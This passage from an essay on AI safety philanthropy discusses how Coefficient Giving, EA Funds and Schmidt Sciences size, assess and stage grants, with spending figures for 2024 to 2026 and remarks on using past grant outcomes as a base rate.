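Its technical AI safety team also applies the three criteria to individual projects. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a training placement with the team, staff write assessments of projects they might start, interview outside experts, pitch neglected work to possible grantees and review unsolicited proposals. They also read the literature and consult many people before writing calls for proposals. Consulting outsiders is a sensible protection against one person's mistake, but it helps less if all the experts are optimistic about a popular agenda.

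Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It is also making decisions faster and has launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious safety projects.

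Deciding faster may be the right response to a short deadline, but it probably calls for a larger discount on each proposal, because estimates will be rougher when there is less time to find mistakes. Coefficient Giving also has trouble hiring enough people to make these estimates. It extended an application deadline in its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* because too few people had applied.

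According to the same post, Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has watched what they achieved, and has private information about the results. This track record may be the best existing material for a base rate in alignment. If its staff recorded what they expected from each grant at the time, they could compare those forecasts with the outcomes to estimate the average success rate and the size of their own errors, which are the main inputs to the shrinkage formula.

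Other funders limit their risk mainly by keeping grants small. EA Funds expects most grants from its new fund to be below $150,000, and plans none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It accepts applications at any time, because it thinks some of the best projects will be ones it would not have thought to request. It plans to report quarterly on what it funded and why. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had assessed the previous fund but decided it could not apply that assessment to the new one, which has a different team and scope (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

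Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, makes larger grants. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to more than $5 million. Projects last one to three years, so a team with a ten-year agenda would have to show some results within that time or find other funding. This time limit works as a form of staged funding, even if it wasn't designed to.
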